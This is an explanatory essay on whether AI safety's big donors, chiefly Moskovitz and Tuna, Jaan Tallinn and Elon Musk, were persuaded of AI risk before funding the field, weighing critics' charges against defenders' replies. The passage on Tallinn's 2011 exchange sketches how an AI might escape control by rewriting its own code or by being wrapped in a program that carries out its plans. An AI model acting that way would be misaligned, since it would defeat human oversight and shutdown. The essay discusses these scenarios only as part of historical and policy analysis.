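# Were AI Safety's Donors Persuaded Before They Gave?

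## The charge that donors made AI safety, and the reply that they were persuaded first

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Some people in the field study weapons that AI could help someone build, and others study AI systems that escape human control. Much of their concern is with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Researchers who study the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and lost privacy, mostly form a separate field, and the two fields have often competed for the same lawmakers' attention.

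A handful of rich people have paid for much of the field's growth. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that distributed it to researchers. Critics usually add Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who both made their money in cryptocurrency. Buterin co-founded the Ethereum network. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Several of these donors have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the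 most good. Many of AI safety's donors and staff came from EA.

Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. It expects to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. Its public grant lists show roughly $400 million for AI safety and related risks in 2025. Tallinn's fund gave about $35 million that year. Claims about how donors have affected AI safety in recent years are therefore mostly about one couple and their advisers.

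Critics look at these sums and charge that donors' money, not the strength of the ideas, explains the rise of AI safety. People inside the field reply that the donors were persuaded before they gave, so the money was an effect of the ideas. Both the charge and the reply are less precise than they sound, and the charge in particular covers several claims that need different evidence.

### How the charge took shape

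Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* was the most detailed early statement of the charge. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022, when it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Open Philanthropy had given far more to think tanks directly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and RAND received more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

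Politico listed the funder's ties to AI companies alongside these grants. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push Congress to require licences for advanced AI that only a few companies could afford. Mike Levine, the funder's spokesperson, answered that such rules would mostly burden big companies and spare small developers, who build less dangerous systems. Other experts disputed this. Levine also called the idea that money motivated the funders "misguided", and Moskovitz pledged to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

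The well-documented grants and ties show that Open Philanthropy had influence in Washington and that its main donor, Moskovitz, had a stake in a company that regulation could affect. Neither this evidence nor a pledge made in 2023 establishes why he came to care about AI.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, put figures to the charge in December 2023. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she advised readers to follow the money and counted half a billion dollars of EA funding since 2014 for work on existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from Tallinn's fund, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and a smaller EA fund. Her count excluded grants for work on nearer harms such as unfairness or disinformation. She also looked at who funded the groups behind the year's two famous open letters. She wrote that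 FLI, whose letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, got nearly 90 percent of its funds from Musk, and that the Center for AI Safety, whose letter compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, got over 90 percent from Open Philanthropy.

Her total then doubled to "over $1 billion". In a post on X, preserved in a bookmark collection titled *Test Information Space*, she explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted $665 million belonging to FLI. Adding it brought them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. But the $665 million is money FLI received, from Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, whereas the half billion counted grants that funders had paid out. The gift is also hard to reconcile with her earlier statement that nearly all of FLI's money came from Musk. Such totals can also count the same dollar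 twice, because large funders give to smaller ones, which then make their own grants.

Other tallies combine more kinds of money. The New York Post covered a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. In the Post's summary, a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The pledges are forecasts, and $5.9 billion is close to everything Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014, so it is hard to see how most of it could be AI money. The same summary puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations together at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, which discusses the report, calls the Post's presentation deceptive. Itemised grants are probably a better starting point than totals in the billions for weighing the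 donors' influence on AI safety.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, gave the charge its best-known name in November 2025. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that Sacks drew on Weiss-Blatt's research and blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that EA billionaires had financed with $1 billion. ("Doomer" is a common insult for someone who thinks AI may kill everyone.) As evidence that the money had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. This is weak evidence, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history. A better test would be whether American opinion changed as the grants grew. Matthew Adelstein,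 a student who writes about EA, told Fortune that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs. If so, grants for work on extinction would not easily explain the distrust.

The charge returned in force in the autumn of 2026. On September 8 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew 159 million views within days. Newton (2026) wrote in the subtitle of *The AI safety vibe shift* that existential risk, "once a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists", was everywhere. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, published in October, Weiss-Blatt (2026) blamed the sudden attention on a credulous press and a small, "extravagantly funded" set of alarmists.

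Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, went further and alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. His evidence includes an open letter of July 2026, which 1,300 employees of AI companies signed and two nonprofits helped organise. He linked Page Hedley, who leads one of the nonprofits, to EA through a 2015 online forum account and a directorship in 2024 and 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. The fund collapsed with FTX in 2022, before Hedley held that post. Hedley had worked at OpenAI in 2017, where, according to the New Yorker, he proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert a dangerous race. Wang's dates are therefore at least as consistent with Hedley forming his views early and later taking jobs that suited them as with donors recruiting him to a cause.

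### Three claims under one name

Critics slide between three versions of the charge, often within one article.

**The invention claim** is that somebody made up the concern, or keeps it alive, to serve donors' business interests. It has supporters on both the left and the right. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) argued that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objected that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared the industry to the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to bad news by spreading doubt. In his view, AI companies respond to the threat of regulation with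 a flood of possible future dangers.

These writers are mostly talking about company heads rather than philanthropists, but the two groups overlap. Musk runs an AI company and Moskovitz has invested in one, so it is fair to put the suspicion to a donor. Even Newton, who took the warnings seriously, granted that AI companies can reasonably be accused of marketing and of trying to capture their regulators.

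The claim that donors "invented" the worry about AI is easy to refute, taken literally, for the donors whom critics name most. Weiss-Blatt lists Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, Buterin and Tallinn as funders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group best known for predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), before Facebook, Ethereum and Skype existed, so the fortunes these donors made from those ventures could not have been the first to fund the worry. Critics are left with the weaker suspicion that a donor took up an existing idea because it was useful to him.

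**The amplification claim** is that money made a marginal concern prominent, whether or not anyone was sincere. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a version of it as background, reporting that over about ten years, rich people from the technology industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on efforts to convince elite institutions that existential risk deserved their attention, and that this produced trained people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Weiss-Blatt made the same point as an accusation, saying that the movement was "top down" and had no grassroots.

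Defenders concede some of this. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accepted that many well-funded groups work to spread the message about AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. But he also concluded, from more than 10,000 posts on X, that accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had done much to generate and spread the attacks on safety advocates after Coxon's resignation. That may well be true, but both campaigns could be funded, so it doesn't rebut the claim that donors amplified the safety message.

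Testing the amplification claim requires a counterfactual, an account of whether existential risk would have stayed on the fringe without the grants. The surge of September 2026 followed a resignation, and nobody has shown that a donor paid for it. A critic can answer that ten years of grants had prepared the journalists and officials who took the resignation seriously. Adding up the grants can't settle that disagreement.

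**The selection claim** is that donors, by choosing what to fund, decided which ideas, groups and methods in the field grew. Politico found a small example. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. Yet Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document hardly proves that fellows were screened for their beliefs, but it does show a funder describing the sort of person it hoped to support.

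The donors did not support Stop AI, a group of protesters in the San Francisco Bay Area who blocked OpenAI's doors because they feared human extinction. In *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025), Weiss-Blatt noted that, unlike most of the organisations she studies, the group had no billionaire backer. It had four full-time members and about fifteen part-time volunteers. People can evidently believe that AI threatens human survival without receiving a grant. We can't tell from one case whether the group stayed small because it lacked money or because its methods put people off.

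### The reply, premise by premise

Open Philanthropy's answer to Sacks does not include the reply that the donors were persuaded first. A spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. This addresses whether the danger is real and the work respectable, but not how Moskovitz and Tuna came to believe in the danger. Adelstein argues in the same article that some wealthy people's agreement about a serious risk is no argument against the risk. He is right, but the charge is partly about how the donors came to hold that belief, which his argument does not address.

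The blogger Scott Alexander comes nearest to making this reply. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argued that the company leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. His main evidence is a 62-page record of a conversation on strategy, dated October 27, 2013, in which Dario Amodei debated MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei was not working in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the company he now runs, existed. The record is good evidence because it dates from the period in question, but it concerns the head of a company and not a donor.

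Alexander also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half of whom put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI at 10 percent or higher. The survey is evidence against the invention claim, since most of these researchers had no company to promote. It is weaker evidence against the amplification claim, because by 2024 the donors had been paying to spread the idea for a decade, and a critic could argue that this spending influenced the researchers' opinions.

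Nobody seems to have written the reply out in full for donors. One can reconstruct it from scattered remarks: Alexander's about timing, Levine's and Moskovitz's about motive, and the common remark in the field that its benefactors came to it by reading and talking. In its complete form it runs:

1. The donor believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe before giving any money to prevent one.
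2. The belief came from argument and evidence, and not from an interest that the belief would serve.
3. The belief caused the gift. Without it, the donor would have spent the money on something else.
4. Therefore the money is an effect of the ideas and not a separate cause of the field's rise.

Each premise can fail on its own. A donor might give to a clever acquaintance's institute first and come to share its views later. Someone with shares in an AI company might find the arguments convincing for reasons that have little to do with their quality. A sincere believer might still give mainly because friends did. And when a couple gives on the advice of professional grantmakers, the advisers' beliefs may have mattered more than the couple's.

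The reply also works much better against one version of the charge than against the other two. If a donor believed first and had nothing to gain by believing, the invention claim fails for that donor. The amplification claim can still be true, because a sincerely persuaded person can make a marginal idea prominent by paying for it. The selection claim can be true as well, because it requires only that donors have favourites, and sincere donors do. Only the conclusion that money is no separate cause contradicts those two claims, and the order of events alone may not establish it.

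### What to ask about each donor

Most of the evidence about donors consists of conversion stories, that is, accounts of how a donor came to believe that AI is dangerous. Donors, and the people who persuaded them, tell these stories often and have some reason to tell them neatly. Five questions make them easier to compare:

- **What did the donor read or hear, from whom, and when?** The "from whom" matters because an earlier donor may have been paying the author's salary.
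- **When did the donor first give to AI safety?** A gift that came before the supposed moment of persuasion breaks the first premise. A gift years afterwards leaves room for other causes.
- **Was the donor already interested in AI?** An essay that reaches somebody with a long-standing fascination may only have given shape to what that person half believed.
- **Did the donor have a financial stake in AI, and did it come before or after the belief?** An investment made first invites the suspicion of motive. One made later may be a consequence of the belief, though it can still colour the donor's judgment from then on.
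- **Does the evidence date from the time, or is it a later recollection?** An email, a dated post or a transcript like the one from 2013 counts for more than an interview ten years on, when the donor knows how the story turned out.

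## Jaan Tallinn: from reading essays to funding

Of the main donors, Tallinn fits the reply best. He read about the danger, wrote to the author, met him and gave money, apparently in that order. He also left unusually good evidence of his thinking, because in 2011 he spent six weeks defending his views against a sceptic who published the correspondence. The money he later made from AI companies is the harder part of his case.

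### A year of reading, an email and $5,000

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, where a classmate's father gave a few bright children access to mainframe computers. He studied physics, founded a video-game company, and in 2003 co-founded Skype and built its back end. He sold his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a Popular Science profile from winter 2018, he was looking for something to do in 2007 when he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that machines smarter than people would end human civilisation in less than thirty years.

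Tallinn soon found that Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 other articles and blog posts. He wrote a program to collect them from the web, sort them by date and format them for his iPhone, and he spent most of a year reading them. He later said that the idea of recursive self-improvement persuaded him most. An AI good enough at programming could improve its own code, the improved version could improve itself further, and people might soon be unable to turn it off. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this possibility in 1965, but Tallinn came across it in Yudkowsky's posts.

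After reading the essays, Tallinn emailed Yudkowsky, introduced himself as one of Skype's founding engineers and agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". Soon afterwards he flew to the San Francisco Bay Area for other meetings, and he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in a Panera Bread. Tallinn then wrote a cheque for $5,000 to SIAI, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow.

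The dates are slightly uncertain. Short versions of the story often put the reading in 2009. Popular Science dates the first essay to 2007 and the meeting to nine years before a conference that its reporter attended with Tallinn, or about 2009. Tallinn's reading took most of a year, which doesn't quite fill that gap, so one of the dates may be wrong. The order of events matters more, and the best evidence for it is the email, in which Tallinn stated the belief before he had met Yudkowsky or given SIAI the $5,000. The rest of the story comes largely from what the two men remembered years later.

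The first gift was tiny for someone with a Skype fortune. By 2018 Tallinn had given more than $600,000 to SIAI, by then renamed MIRI, or roughly $70,000 a year since the meeting. He had also given more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He was spreading his money among 11 organisations with different approaches, hoping that one would work. One would expect small gifts that grow over the years from a man who was convinced of a danger but unsure who could do anything about it, and also from a man who was gradually joining a community. The email counts against the idea that he acquired the basic belief by joining, but his confidence in particular groups may well have grown that way.

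SIAI's earlier donors helped pay for some of the writing that persuaded Tallinn. Yudkowsky posted the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, four years before SIAI existed, but he wrote many of the later posts while he worked there. A critic could say that Tallinn's case only moves the question back to those earlier donors and their reasons for giving.

### The argument with Karnofsky and Amodei

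On May 10, 2011, Tallinn spoke by phone with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was trying to assess SIAI. Dario Amodei, who would co-found Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) paraphrases the call and includes the emails the two exchanged until June 24.

Karnofsky first asked whether SIAI had produced anything likely to be useful. Tallinn replied that he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem, and he said SIAI was the first group to bring it to his attention. This is fairly good evidence that he was not worried about AI before he read the essays. He also said that SIAI seemed to have enough money for what it was then doing, which suggests that he was not using the conversation with a charity evaluator to raise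 funds.

Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do.) He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who will try a treatment even if the timing is poor, because the alternative is to do nothing.

Karnofsky thought the whole problem was timing. Designing safety tools in 2011 seemed to him like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He expected teams of people and computers to outperform any computer working alone for a long time, including at studying intelligence itself. He thought such a team could quickly repeat all of SIAI's work and go much further, which would make that work moot. Tallinn accepted that this could happen. But he later wrote that one can't simply assume it will, any more than one can assume that an asteroid will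 hit the earth this afternoon. One would need a plausible account of how such a team would arise in time.

Tallinn had said that the work felt like trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei, raising a different objection, doubted that the comparison fitted at all. He said SIAI's notions of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they most likely "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". There might be no bomb, or the steps that looked like defusing it might set it off. Tallinn answered that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, and he found it hard to imagine building minds as far above ours as ours are above an insect's without changing everything again. He thought this put the burden of proof on anyone who said SIAI's work could not be useful. His answer gives a reason to expect great change, but it doesn't really address Amodei's point that nobody yet knew enough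 to prepare for it.

Most of the emails concern a design that Karnofsky compared to Google Maps. The program would take a goal from its user, predict the results of every available action, score those results against the goal and display the best plan. It would not carry out the plan, just as Google Maps shows a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky expected the first AGI to look like this, because people find such software useful and easy to control. He agreed that it would still be "enormously dangerous", since a malicious owner could use it to take over the world, but he thought research on how to give an AI good goals of its own would not help with that.

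Tallinn thanked him for "a scenario that i hadn't even considered" and came back the next day with three cases:

1. The program can't predict what changes to its own code would do. In that case it is no more powerful than the people who built it, and there is no sudden leap in ability to worry about.
2. It can predict the effects of such changes and goes on to make them. This is the runaway self-improvement that SIAI feared.
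3. It could improve itself but for some reason doesn't. This is unstable, because anyone could attach a simple second program that keeps asking it what to do next and carries out the answers. Tallinn's example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

He later added that if several groups owned such systems, each would be under pressure to make its own system more powerful and to stop waiting for human approval.

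Karnofsky wasn't persuaded. He thought an owner who wanted power would ask the program for weapons straight away and would be afraid to let it rewrite itself. It also wasn't clear to him that the program could rewrite itself usefully, since evolution had shaped human thinking by trial and error over millions of years and a program could not repeat that. He pointed out that people had written the best chess programs themselves rather than leaving a machine to learn the game from its rules. But in 2017 DeepMind, a company in which Tallinn had invested, showed that its program AlphaZero could learn chess that way.

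By the end, each man thought the other's position required too many things to be true at once. Tallinn wrote that SIAI's work would have very little value only if one were at least 99 percent sure that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. He gave this combination less than a 10 percent chance, and probably less than 1 percent. Karnofsky replied that this was close to his view but left out the two outcomes he thought most likely. Narrower AI might make SIAI's work obsolete first, or the whole framework might be wrong and "all of these conversations will seem silly in 50 years". He said SIAI's usefulness depended on a long chain of questionable assumptions.

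They disagreed less about the danger than this suggests. Tallinn put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10 percent or more, and Karnofsky said that this didn't sound unreasonable. They mostly disagreed about whether SIAI could help. This matters for the reply's third premise, that belief in the danger caused the gift. A person could share much of Tallinn's worry and still see no reason to write SIAI a cheque, so Tallinn's gifts also depended on his opinion of the people there. He vouched for their intelligence on the strength of his conversations with them and his own long experience as a programmer. Karnofsky, who had looked for technical credentials and found few, would not. (He later changed his mind about the cause and advised Moskovitz and Tuna to fund it.)

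The exchange shows that Tallinn had reasons, could state them and adjusted them when pressed, before he helped to found a research centre at Cambridge or invested in Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of how he came to believe, because the reasons someone gives for a cause after joining it may not be the reasons they joined. The exchange took place about four years after he found the first essay and two years after his first donation. By then he was citing Bostrom's unpublished book and Yudkowsky's posts, hoping to meet Bostrom the following week, and expecting to speak at SIAI's Singularity Summit in October.

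The notes of the call also need careful reading because both men edited them. Karnofsky noticed that Tallinn had removed a remark about how important it was to prevent a takeoff too fast for people to react to. Tallinn explained that he had found more precise wording. The change looks harmless, but the "double digits" estimate comes from the same edited text. The emails are better evidence because they show Tallinn working out his answers over days and correcting himself when Karnofsky found a fault.

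The arguments only partly explain why Tallinn became a funder. Karnofsky and Amodei heard them too, and in 2011 neither was convinced that SIAI's work was worthwhile. Something about Tallinn made him more receptive. It may have been his experience as a programmer, since software often does things its author didn't intend, or the fact that he was rich, had left his company and wanted a new project. None of these is a financial motive.

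### Money to make the worry respectable

In 2012 Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He gave close to $200,000 at the start, about forty times his first gift to SIAI. CSER's researchers also study climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons. "Those are really just gateway drugs," Tallinn told Popular Science. He hoped these more familiar dangers would attract people who would then stay because of AI.

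By Tallinn's account, Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times but began to take them seriously only when someone known for practical work in software did. Tallinn has described this as a deliberate strategy. He checked arguments from little-known people for mistakes, as he would check a program, and then attached his reputation to the ones that survived so that others would listen.

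Tallinn's case fits the first half of the reply very well, because he believed before he gave, but it fits the second half badly. He then used his money and his name to get the idea a hearing it had not received without him, as the amplification claim describes. Critics can accept every date in his conversion story and still point to CSER as a case of a donor making a marginal concern respectable. It is harder to say how much his support mattered, since Price and Rees brought academic standing that he lacked and might have found another backer.

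Tallinn's giving later grew much larger, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2018 he half-jokingly explained that he had decided to give faster because he thought the human economy quite likely wouldn't survive the arrival of human-level AI, so there was no point in having the most money when money became meaningless. This is some of the better evidence that his belief was driving the gifts, because his reason for hurrying came directly from it, and a donor who gave for reputation or companionship would have no particular reason to hurry.

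### Shares in DeepMind and Anthropic

The reply's second premise, about motive, holds up well for Tallinn's early years. His original fortune came from internet telephony, and Skype had nothing to gain from fear of AI. His known stakes in AI companies came later. He wrote to Yudkowsky before DeepMind was founded in 2010, so he can't have held a stake in it then. He may have invested before the 2011 exchange, though. During the call he told Amodei that he would look to "neuroscientists and AGI startups" for new insights. That description fits DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had trained as a neuroscientist. If Tallinn already held shares by then, he had a small financial interest in the subject that the published notes don't mention, but it would not explain a belief he had put in writing about two years before.

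The order is clearer for Anthropic. Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn, among others, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian retelling of a Forbes report. Tallinn then led the company's first funding round, which Moskovitz joined, as the EA Forum's *Anthropic* page records. This was ten years after the two men had argued about bombs and more than a decade after the email to Yudkowsky, so the investment can't have caused a belief that Tallinn held by 2009.

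Tallinn feared AI but invested in AI companies because he hoped to steer the technology towards safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, an interview from April 2023. He had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups. His argument depends on whether companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic would have raised the same sum without him. If so, his money did not speed them up, and it gave some influence to a worried investor instead of an indifferent one. If they would have raised less, he helped to build what he feared. The second possibility is most likely when a company is new and has few backers, especially if he led its first round.

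Tallinn had himself given an argument against the plan. In 2018 he said he supported nonprofits almost exclusively, because an organisation that aims at both profit and the good of the world has to trade one for the other. By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed", and he complained that people who were concerned about AI in private tried in public to avoid any step that would address it. It is awkward for an investor to say this about his own strategy, which makes his stated reason more believable but doesn't show that it was a good one.

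The failed plan left Tallinn with a very valuable stake in Anthropic. By late November 2026 it had made him a billionaire, if the headline in Forbes.kz is right, but Semafor had already called him one in 2023, so the term may be used loosely. Whatever he believed in 2009, he now has a large financial interest in one of the companies whose dangers he warns about. A critic could reasonably ask whether that has since affected his judgment, for example about which companies deserve trust.

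His public statements don't look like an attempt to protect the investment. In March 2023 he signed FLI's pause letter. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in December 2026 that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. He said AI was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". That same week, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its index of 100 large companies.

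The BBC noted the common suspicion that the biggest developers ask for rules to protect their lead. The moratorium Tallinn wants could do this, because it would let people go on using current models, and the leading companies could keep selling theirs without fear that a rival would train a better one. But much of Anthropic's value presumably lies in models it has yet to build, and a long halt would stop it from building them. Tallinn also described the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction, and it is hard to see how he gains from that as an investor in the company. Still, saying so is easier than selling his shares or giving them away, and what he does with that fortune will be better evidence of his motives than what he says in interviews.

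## Elon Musk: a book, a conference and a $10 million gift

Musk's gift to FLI in January 2015 was about fifty times what Tallinn had given CSER at its start. Musk had been warning about AI in public for about seven months before he gave, which supports the reply's first premise. But *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how machines smarter than people might escape human control, doesn't fully explain his giving. He was worried before the book came out, and he later gave about four times as much to a new laboratory that set out to build AI.

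### A college list that grew

On a podcast in March 2015, Musk said that as a student he had asked himself what would most affect the future of humanity. Business Insider's *5 things Elon Musk believed would change the future of humanity* quotes him naming the internet, sustainable energy, space exploration, artificial intelligence and rewriting human genetics. He thought the first three "would definitely be positive", which hints at early doubts about AI.

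Musk had told this story before without mentioning AI. In an interview with Physics World between SpaceX's first and second test launches, he named three areas from his college days: the internet, space and clean energy. He named the same three to Wharton Magazine in 2010. Neither version contradicts the longer list, since he was naming fields he had wanted to work in. A June 2008 museum interview is harder to reconcile with it. In The Henry Ford's *Transcript of a Video Oral History Interview with Elon Musk* (2009), he says he tried to think which problems would "most affect the future of humanity", and that the three most important were the internet, energy and space.

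After 2015 Musk kept AI on the list, for example in Y Combinator's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, an interview with Sam Altman. In 2026 his lawyer told a jury that Musk had worried since college about computers becoming smarter than people, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a 'Terminator Outcome'*. None of the three earlier tellings mentions AI, so the list is weak evidence of an early interest in it and weaker evidence of an early fear, though he may well have thought about AI as a student.

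### A warning from the founder of DeepMind

The evidence is better for 2012, when Musk met DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis at a conference and later showed him round SpaceX's factory. Isaacson (2023) describes their talk in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. According to Gizmodo's retelling of a New York Times report, Hassabis said the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists there, a possibility Musk had never considered.

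Both accounts date from years afterwards and probably rest on the memories of the same two men. They agree that the idea surprised Musk, which fits badly with a worry he had held since college. His stated reason for investing has some support from before anyone was suing over his motives. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported in October 2014 that he had told CNBC that June that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them.

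This conversation complicates the reply, because the man who warned Musk ran an AI company and wanted him to invest in it. Musk's belief and his financial stake also began at almost the same time, so the order of events doesn't separate them as clearly as it does for Tallinn.

His conduct over the next two years is more useful evidence. According to Isaacson, he kept raising the danger with Google's Larry Page, who dismissed it. When Google moved to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013, Musk and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. They failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. An investor who wanted a quick profit would have welcomed Google's offer, but Musk seems to have cared more about who controlled the company.

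### What the book can have done

In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told a symposium at MIT that AI was "our biggest existential threat", compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and said governments should begin to regulate it. Journalists reported these remarks at the time, so they are the strongest evidence that he believed AI was dangerous before he gave.

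By August, Musk had already invested in DeepMind, argued with Page for more than a year and tried to stop a takeover. This limits how much the book can have influenced him and supports the view that he would have become involved without Bostrom. He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, another book about how AI might end human existence, so he had a second source for much the same argument.

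The book may have had a more modest influence, by giving Musk a fuller case and an Oxford philosopher to cite. In June he was still referring to *The Terminator*, and by October he was talking about existential threats, though people use that phrase without having read Bostrom. Without the book, he might also have gone into AI caring less about safety. He was already alarmed in 2013, which makes this less likely, but nobody can test it.

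*Superintelligence* may have mattered more for bringing Bostrom into contact with prominent people. In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, he recalled that academics had completely ignored the subject for years. The podcast's host calls the book a "surprise hit". By March 2015 Bostrom was speaking at TED, a conference popular with technology investors, about keeping a "superintelligent genie" in its bottle (Lashinsky, *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, 2015). That summer Fortune named Bill Gates alongside Musk among the famous people who feared AI. None of this shows that the book changed rich readers' minds. Musk, the best-documented case, already agreed with it, and its effect on his opinions may have been smaller than the help his tweet gave the book.

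### Four days in Puerto Rico

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of FLI, thought the argument about AI had become "completely dysfunctional". People such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were raising alarms from outside the research community. Many researchers ignored them or worried that such talk would hurt their funding. The two groups hardly met, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. So Tegmark invited both to a conference in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015. The invitation included two photographs side by side, one of a man shovelling snow off his car and one of the hotel beach.

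The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes the conference's goal as identifying research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Journalists could not attend, and participants could not share each other's remarks without permission. Nearly 80 people appear in the group photograph. They include DeepMind's three founders, Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI that December, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Yudkowsky came with colleagues from MIRI, and Bostrom with colleagues from FHI. Economists discussed jobs, and lawyers discussed liability for self-driving car accidents. On the Sunday, Musk spoke alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

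Tallinn helped pay for the conference, together with FLI and CSER, both of which he had co-founded. The organisers had also invited "some potential funders", as one speaker in *The Last Invention* calls them. Besides Musk, the guests included Howie Lempel, who advised Good Ventures on catastrophic risks, according to the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

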